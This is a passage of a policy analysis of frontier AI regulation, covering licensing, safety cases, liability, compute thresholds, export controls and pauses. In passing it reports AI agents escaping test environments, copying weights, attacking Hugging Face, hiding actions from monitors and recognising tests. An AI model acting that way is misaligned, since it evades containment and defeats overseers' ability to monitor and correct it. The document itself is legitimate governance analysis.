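Fines of this size would not deter a large company alone. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is about 26 minutes' revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is stronger than any fine, but it concerns the European market. It would not obviously allow the Commission to halt a training run in California or a company's internal use of an unreleased model. The Code is also weaker before release. Signatories promise not to proceed with development if the risk is unacceptable, but the full assessment is due only before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests until then.

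### Paperwork or evidence

Critics who want stricter rules think these laws leave too much to the companies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as a "weaker sequel" to the bill that Newsom vetoed. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable, so it can satisfy every requirement on paper while running a dangerous model on its servers. Critics who want fewer rules object to the same paperwork as a burden with no proven benefit, and they can point out that the companies with the best compliance departments do not necessarily have the safest models.

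Defenders reply that reporting was never supposed to be enough by itself. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and that the state may need further laws if smaller companies' models become dangerous. They also found that some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient to protect the public. A legal duty at least requires careless companies to report, and lets prosecutors pursue them if their reports are false.

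The laws are also meant to produce the evidence that later rules would need. The Carnegie Endowment expects developers to learn through practice which tests and safeguards work, so that regulators can adopt methods already tried. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Code goes beyond earlier company practice because it requires companies to consider a model's tendencies and its access to tools as well as its capabilities. Reporting rules also fit Thierer's argument for trial and error better than a ban does, because they let developers experiment and require them to record what goes wrong.

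So far, the public has seen little of this evidence. Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to state officials in confidence, and these documents are exempt from disclosure laws. California must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027 and New York in 2028, while the Illinois bill sets 2029. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028. The AI Office receives full Model Reports, but signatories need only publish summaries, and only where managing the risk requires it. As of late 2026, outsiders therefore cannot tell how well developers comply.

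Confidentiality is defensible when a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit, and it does less harm if officials learn enough to act. The more serious problem is that the state laws count so few events as incidents. Useful evidence about irreversible catastrophes has to come from near misses, such as an agent that left its test environment or a model that copied its weights and was caught. The Code requires companies to include patterns of near misses when they report a serious incident. The states could make their laws far more useful by requiring reports of near misses even when nobody is hurt, and New York's new AI office can already add reporting requirements by regulation.

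## Permission before the fact and liability after it

A licensing law would let officials refuse a project on safety grounds, which the three state laws do not. The developer could not proceed until it had shown that its model was safe enough, so any doubt would count against the developer. Liability lets the developer proceed but makes it pay for the damage afterwards.

### How a licence would work

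Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, pointed out that fines punish a company only after it has broken a rule. They suggested that governments might instead require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already work under such rules. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing could be too burdensome for the models of 2023, and that only evidence of possible large-scale harm would justify it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed licensing before the US Senate, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approving frontier models.

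A licensing law needs a trigger to determine who must apply. A compute threshold is convenient because a company can estimate a training run's computing needs before it begins, but learns what the model can do only later. OpenAI would prefer a trigger based on capability. The Greek news site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the company favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare across laboratories and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

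The developer then applies for a licence. Before training, it might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and has assessed the risks of the planned run. Before release, it would also submit test results for the finished model and the findings of outside experts. The regulator can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a limit on who may use the model. After that, the developer reports regularly, inspectors visit, and the regulator reassesses the model when new information about it emerges. If the developer breaks the conditions, the regulator can withdraw the licence. Withdrawal can't recall weights that the developer has already published, so a regulator should demand stronger evidence before an open release.

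A licence required only for release would not cover models that are stolen before release or used inside the company, and some models may never be sold. Anderljung and colleagues therefore also consider licensing development, and cite two American precedents for regulating research. Anyone who flies an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, assess their security and accept inspections.

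Getting permission also takes time. OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, so a 90-day review like the one in the 2024 Senate bill would have lasted longer than the gap between models. Delay is a drawback for most products, but for a technology that might cause extinction it is part of the benefit, provided that testers use the time to learn something.

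### What a safety case contains

A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to older safety-critical industries. According to *ai safety cases*, a short Alignment Forum entry, a typical case describes where and how people will use the system, what could go wrong, which controls reduce the danger and how much risk remains.

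Suppose a company wants permission to test hacking agents in a sealed computer system. Its case might claim that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors will notice any agent that gets out, and that staff can stop it in time. The company would support each claim with evidence, such as records of its best models trying and failing to escape. OpenAI could have written much the same case before July 2026, and all three claims would have been wrong. A good reviewer would have asked for the logs of earlier training runs, which already showed agents reaching the internet.

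AISI has argued that capability tests are enough to rule out an irreversible loss of control as long as models lack the abilities needed to cause one. For more capable models, a developer would have to argue that the model would not try, or that people could stop it if it did. Both claims are harder to support, because models can often recognise a test.

OpenAI moved towards safety cases in September 2026, while it had paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning that cover alignment, containment and monitoring, including an alert system that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI wrote that the paperwork for a run should "ideally" amount to a safety case and called this an "aspirational north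 star", which was weaker than a promise to keep training paused until a full safety case existed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. By 18 November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

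OpenAI still judges its own cases, and outsiders have found flaws that it missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing risks because a list can omit the one that matters.

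A regulator would need experts of its own to find such gaps. Anderljung and colleagues warn that when officials know much less than the companies they supervise, the companies can end up steering them, a problem known as regulatory capture. They recommend independent advice, staff rotation and a waiting period before former regulators may work for companies they regulated. These measures are of little use unless the government can hire people who could otherwise work at a frontier laboratory.

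Licensing may also protect large firms from competition, because small firms can't afford the paperwork. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. This objection is fairly weak at the frontier, since small firms can't afford to build a leading model anyway. It becomes stronger if computing gets cheaper and the licensing threshold stays the same, because the law would then apply to smaller firms whose models aren't near the frontier.

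### How safe is safe enough

A regulator that reads a safety case has to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Nuclear regulators use numerical targets. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Its staff use a simpler benchmark, a chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. British regulators also aim to keep the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to 1 in 10 million a year, and treat 1 in 100,000 as the limit that a new plant should meet.

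Engineers estimate these chances by dividing an accident into steps. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators then fail one time in 200, and its operators fail to restore cooling one time in 20. The chance of core damage by this route is

0.1 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000 a year.

Engineers can base such figures on the long service records of generators and pumps, and can correct the result from experience. At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American benchmark.

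Nobody can yet defend a comparable number for permanent loss of control, because it has never happened and there is no record from which to calculate a failure rate. The failures that would lead to it are not independent either. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in a million. But a capable agent, unlike a broken generator, might work out how to defeat all of them at once. If the chance of that is even 1 in 1,000, the true risk is about a thousand times the one-in-a-million estimate.

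Testing can't easily fill the gap. If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a rate of 1 in 10 million, a developer would need 30 million runs without a failure under realistic conditions, and might have to repeat them for the next model. The review in which Anthropic found three break-ins covered less than 1% of that number.

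A legislature could still set a target, such as a yearly extinction risk of 0.01%. But a licensing law would require developers to show that their models meet the target, and they have no way to do so. A strict numerical limit would therefore forbid every frontier training run until the science improved, which people who think the danger is large may want. A legislature that wants developers to be able to get a licence has to use indirect standards, such as repeated failed escape attempts by the strongest models available, and accept that nobody knows how much risk remains.

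### The bills before Congress

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have moved away from licensing. Their earlier framework, which *Certified Safe* quotes, would have required a licence conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reports. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced that September, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before deploying such a model, the developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

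However, the bill sets no pass mark. If the tests showed that a model deceived its operators, the department would describe the risk in a report, and a developer that had cooperated could release the model anyway. The bill also defines "deploy" much as the 2024 bill did, so the prohibition does not cover internal use. Officials might still learn about an internal model, because the duty to cooperate extends to companies starting a training run.

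The bill's main purpose is to collect evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. A MIRI researcher praised this approach in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a foundation for later regulation. The libertarian magazine Reason objected, in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), that the bill would let the department nationalise a company's technology and so discourage innovation. The bill would only require the department to develop options, "including potential nationalization". The duty to hand over weights, a developer's most valuable secret, is a stronger reason for Reason's concern about innovation.

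Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to favour waiting for evidence too. In a June 2026 essay, he explained that his company had supported disclosure laws first because rules written too early might impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. But he no longer thought disclosure was enough, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs.

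In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which goes further than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in one respect. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Developers would also have to write safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent reviews (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

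Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape.

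| Proposal | What the developer must do | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing, as Anderljung and colleagues describe it | Show that it meets safety standards | Refuse or withdraw the licence |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Supply material for government tests | Bar deployment if the developer does not cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act | Write plans, report incidents and accept outside reviews | Suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
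| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish plans and accept outside reviews | Persuade a federal judge that grave harm is near |

Under the last two proposals, the government must justify stopping a developer, so the developer can proceed when the evidence is uncertain. This is a reasonable way to protect businesses from arbitrary officials, but "imminent" and "near-term" are poor standards for irreversible harm. A misaligned model may look harmless until it has enough access to resist control, and by the time officials can prove the danger is imminent, it may be too late to act.

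Some newer proposals come closer to a licence. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and let the government block unsafe ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before its models pass each set level of capability. They left open who would enforce this. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval before deployment, as well as banning superintelligence. Any such law would face "an uphill battle", even with Democrats in control of Congress from 2027, partly because Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing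 AI's worst harms* (2026).

### Making developers pay

Liability can work without officials who can judge a safety case. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers, including those no regulator has listed, and it usually knows its own model best. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company took too little care. Strict liability requires the victim to show only that the company's activity caused the harm, which helps when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants mandatory liability and criminal penalties for developers whose AI breaks the law.

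This incentive is too weak when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion is deciding whether to run a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $10 billion, but the firm can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected cost is only $0.5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, although the safeguard would be worth five times its price to society. A firm's expected legal cost for causing human extinction is zero, because nobody would be left to sue.

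The law professor Gabriel Weil offers a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since courts can't collect after a catastrophe, he wants them to collect earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. The company would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages to cover the catastrophic risk it had imposed on everyone else. The firm in the example escapes $9.5 billion of expected cost. If a near miss of this kind is 5% likely, the punitive damages would have to be

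$9.5 billion ÷ 0.05 = $190 billion.

The firm could pay that. If a near miss were only 1% likely, the figure would be $950 billion, which the firm could not pay. Weil's remedy therefore requires near misses to be much more common than catastrophes, and it gives no protection against a disaster that comes without warning. For extinction, the remedy also works only if the probability is tiny. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, close to the figure American agencies use, a 0.1% chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 trillion, far more than any company could pay. At 1 in 10 million, the expected cost falls to $8 billion, which punitive damages could cover.

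The attack on Hugging Face exposed a limited amount of private data, so ordinary damages might be modest. To set punitive damages, a jury would also have to estimate the chance that similar behaviour would end in disaster, and regulators lack that estimate too. A rough estimate may still be better than treating the risk as zero, as the law does now. American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that these damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation.

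The prospect of enormous damages could also encourage companies to hide near misses. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it might have told fewer if each notice could lead to a claim for billions. Weil's remedy would work best alongside compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a heavy penalty for concealment.

Weil would also make developers buy insurance. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents could inspect the company, charge more for risky projects and refuse to cover the riskiest. If the law forbade operating without cover, an insurer's refusal would have much the same effect as a regulator denying a licence. But insurers base their prices on past claims, and there have been few involving AI. No insurer could pay $10 trillion, and none would pay after extinction, so competition would push the premium for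 such losses towards zero. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but Congress capped their liability because private insurers would not cover the largest accidents.

Courts can sometimes act before a catastrophe by ordering a company to stop. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the case has merit, and others ask whether such an order would violate the constitutional right to free speech. Even if Uthmeier won, the order would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide what counts as safe without a statute that defines it.

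A legislature that adopts licensing must decide whether a licence protects its holder from lawsuits. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Liability would give companies more reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed, which matters because the regulator would rely largely on their evidence. Companies could fairly object that they might have to pay for harm after doing everything the regulator asked.

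## Computing power as the thing regulated

Governments can regulate computing power directly, as well as using it to decide who needs a licence. They can cap how much a developer may use or control who gets the chips. Officials can enforce a cap without judging a safety case or predicting how a model will behave.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Algorithms and trained models are information that can cross a border in seconds, whereas AI chips are physical objects that cost roughly $30,000 each. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

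Regulating chips also lets a government act before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that waited until after training would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Even a developer that deleted all its copies could not prove to a rival state that it had done so.

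The weak point of regulating compute is that its link to danger is uncertain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so their draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets its limits low.

### What each threshold triggers

The draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴ FLOP. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department. The bill is still in committee,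 according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

The last column of the table shows how long sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to reach each threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, lower threshold | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 1 week |
| MIRI's draft treaty, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | 2 years |
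| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed "systemic risk", with duties to test, report and secure the model | 20 years |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 10²⁵ | A pause, then a charter | 20 years |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, with a safety plan for large developers | 200 years |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | Federal testing before deployment | 200 years |

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than longer ones but faster to process. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so half that speed is a reasonable assumption. Sixteen chips then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the times are

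10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62.5 million seconds, or about 2 years.

Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it applies only when half the weights are zero. Training with 16-bit numbers, as many developers do, would roughly double the times.

Scher and colleagues chose sixteen H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, as the largest cluster anyone would be allowed to keep outside a monitored facility. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its owner could secretly exceed the lower training threshold after a week, but would have to run it for two years to reach the upper one. The limit on cluster size therefore does much to enforce the limit on training.

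MIRI's thresholds are far stricter than any now in law. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download either model, and both fall below the EU's threshold. The treaty would forbid new training runs of that size, though people could keep using existing models. A limit this low makes sense to someone who thinks the next few steps in capability could be fatal, but would be hard to justify to anyone who mainly wants developers to write safety plans.

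The EU's 10²⁵ threshold is also flexible. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model's abilities justify that. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary replace its 10²⁶ definition, but only through a rule that Congress approved, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

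Some bills regulate data centres instead of training runs. The 2024 Senate bill from Romney and his colleagues covered data centres able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at half speed, a data centre of that size would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Compliance with a moratorium is easy to check, since nobody can hide a building site that large, but developers could keep using their existing data centres or build new ones abroad.

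### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is so wide that relying on any single figure would be unwise.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the law prohibits runs above 10²⁴, which leaves a hundredfold margin. If the requirement falls by a factor of *k* each year, the margin lasts ln 100 ÷ ln *k* years:

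| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the hundredfold margin is gone |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years |

After that, a developer could build the dangerous model without breaking the limit. At the threefold rate, the requirement would fall to 10²² after 8.4 years, and a cluster of sixteen H100s could then train the model in a week without anyone's approval.

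A government can keep lowering the compute threshold, but each time the rules will cover more universities and small firms whose work is harmless, and inspectors will have to find smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Barnett thinks governments will probably need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. He suggests officials could track the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. Such restrictions would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because they would make it illegal to investigate certain ideas. They would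 also fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

A cap on compute should slow algorithmic progress somewhat even without a ban on research, since researchers need chips to find out which ideas work at scale. Past rates of algorithmic progress come from years when the supply of chips grew quickly, so they may overstate progress under a strict cap. Nobody has tried such a cap, so a cautious legislator would not count on this effect.

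### Other ways around a limit on training

A training threshold doesn't count the computing power a model uses after training. Models can do better on hard problems when they run for longer, so a model trained just below the limit could become dangerous once someone gave it enough chips. Barnett notes that this may be manageable if the extra work requires a large cluster, because inspectors would already be monitoring it. If a small cluster is enough, inspectors would have to watch how people use models as well as how they train them.

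Distillation raises a similar problem, because a small model's own training compute leaves out the compute that went into the larger model it learned from. A cap on new frontier models would limit what future small models could learn this way, but models trained before the cap could still be used as teachers. Someone could distil a model trained with 10²⁶ operations into a new one using far fewer than 10²⁴. A law could count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, but officials would then need to know where the student's training data came from.

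In distributed training, a developer splits one run among clusters in different places. A cluster of sixteen H100s completes about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, so twenty of them, with 320 chips worth about $10 million at 2025 prices, could together reach 10²⁵ in a year. This assumes that the clusters lose no time exchanging data over the internet, which is unrealistic with present methods, though researchers are working on better ones. Barnett's first remedy is to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters. Internet providers could also look for the traffic from such a run, although a skilled developer might disguise it.

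Chips that officials can't find undermine the limit more directly. Barnett warns that a government expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips, or refuse to let outsiders count those in its military data centres. Smuggled chips are also hard to trace because they leave few records. Even if officials found 99% of a stock of 10 million chips, the remaining 100,000 would be enough to train a frontier model.

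### Export controls in late 2026

The United States already controls who can buy advanced chips. Since 2022 it has restricted sales to China, mainly for military and commercial reasons. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, Nvidia may sell vetted Chinese-owned firms its older H200 and H20 chips, with a 25% tariff on eligible chips, but not its stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping the permitted chips too, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

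TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on 16 November with an interim rule. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and operators of data centres with American AI chips must check their customers more carefully, according to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. The Straits Times reports that the rule also limits sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access.

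Smuggling has been hard to stop. An American indictment described by Wallstreet-online alleges that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number plates from real servers to dummies, so that inspectors would not notice the real ones had gone to China. A study reported by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the method is reliable, it could help investigators catch violations, but only after training and only when they can get the weights.

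Export controls on chips do little for human survival on their own, because they change who has the chips, not how much computing power exists. An American company can still train whatever it likes with chips that a Chinese company cannot buy. The controls might give American developers enough of a lead to spend more time on safety, if they chose to. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and a less concentrated supply chain would make a worldwide limit harder to enforce.

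Export controls are useful for long-term survival mainly because their licences and customer checks create records of where chips are and who uses them, which any later cap on computing power would need. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, lists export controls among the means of preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world. The bipartisan AI OVERWATCH Act (2026) also deals with chip exports. LegiScan lists it as having gone to a Senate committee on 30 April.

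### Location checks and limits built into chips

A trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it is not in mainland China. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

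In May 2025, US senator Tom Cotton proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. That December, Nvidia said it was developing optional software to show where its chips are. Someone can defeat a location check by extracting the chip's key and putting it in another device. The check also can't show who is using the chip or for what, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company had rented it to train a frontier model.

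Engineers could go further and build limits into the hardware. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a signed permit, or it might be unable to connect to more than a set number of other chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slower connections hinder training more than they hinder ordinary use. The United States tried a version of this with its 2022 rules, which led Nvidia to sell China the H800, an H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s by organising the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for one another. By then, the United States had banned further H800 sales.

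Nobody has yet shown that limits built into a chip can withstand a government that owns the chip and has years to take it apart. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms that can distinguish training from ordinary use, but they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first. Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. This requires no new technology, but it ends every useful service the chips provide.

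American law has not yet adopted these ideas either. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require officials to propose ways of continuously monitoring hardware and cloud computing, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. This would give Congress a plan to consider but would not impose a duty on chip makers.

### What a compute limit does about each danger

A limit on training makes it harder for a hostile group to build a frontier model, though few such groups could afford one anyway. It does almost nothing to stop a group that steals or downloads an existing model, because running one takes few chips. General thresholds can also miss specialised tools. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, since even a small model can be useful for designing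 a pathogen.

The case for limiting computing power is stronger for loss of control than for hostile use. If nobody can train a system powerful enough to escape human control, it doesn't matter whether a developer would have been careless, malicious or unlucky. A limit would not make existing models safer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have behaved the same way under a limit introduced after they were trained. Monitoring large clusters could still help after an escape by leaving a rogue system fewer places to run many copies of itself.

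A cap on computing power can also reduce structural harm because it restrains all competitors at once, but this benefit disappears if one major country stays out.

### Thresholds based on capability or on the developer

Critics of compute thresholds would rather regulate what a model can do. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A fixed threshold can therefore cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones. OpenAI has proposed perplexity and other tests as a better measure.

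A capability threshold is useful for deciding which safeguards a finished model needs, but much less useful for deciding whether to allow training, because testers have nothing to test until some training has taken place. Developers can pause training to test a partly trained model, as the European Code expects, but the model may recognise the test or gain an ability between two tests. The Sanders-Casar bill uses a compute threshold for its pause and a capability threshold for its permanent ban, which covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Prosecutors and developers could argue for years about whether a model meets that description, but they could use the data centre's records to settle a dispute about whether training reached 10²⁵ operations.

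Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the developer, identified by a characteristic such as its annual spending on AI research. The rules would cover everything the company does, including its internal use of models and its experiments with methods that need little compute. A company could not avoid them by training a model slightly below a compute threshold. A spending trigger would also cover the well-funded start-ups that the state laws' revenue thresholds miss.

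But a rule that covers only big spenders would miss a small team that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, and would be hard to apply to a secret government project. It also doesn't limit what a covered company may build. A legislature could use spending to decide which companies to supervise and capability tests to decide what safeguards those companies need. To prevent a system from being built at all, it would still need a limit that applies before training, and compute is the only quantity inspectors can currently measure for that purpose.

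## Pauses, slower development and bans

A limit on training can last six months, be permanent, or be written in advance and take effect only if officials decide they need it. People who want to "stop AI" may mean any of these, and someone can support one while opposing another.

A pause temporarily stops work on the most capable systems. Under an agreed slower pace, developers keep working but limit how fast capability grows. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "off switch" for the technology, law and institutions that would let governments stop AI development later. A ban makes a whole class of systems illegal. "Halt" is a broader term for any stop to the development of more capable AI, whether for a fixed period or until stated conditions are met.

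| Instrument | What starts it | What it restricts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A decision, often after an accident | Work on the most capable systems | A date passes, or someone decides that conditions are met |
| Slower pace | An agreement among companies or states | The speed of progress | The parties change the agreement |
| Off switch | Nothing, until governments choose to use it | Very little until then | Governments stop maintaining it |
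| Ban | A law or treaty | Any system that fits a definition | Repeal, or conditions written into the ban |

Barnett points out that slowing AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it. A government that prepares for one has therefore mostly prepared for the other.

### Calls to stop or slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who was starting his own AI company at the time, but no leading laboratory paused.

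The institute's next statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence rather than a pause of a set length. The prohibition would be lifted only once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Such a broad coalition was possible partly because the statement doesn't restrict ordinary AI development. But nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government that adopted the prohibition would have to restrict some runs that would have been harmless.

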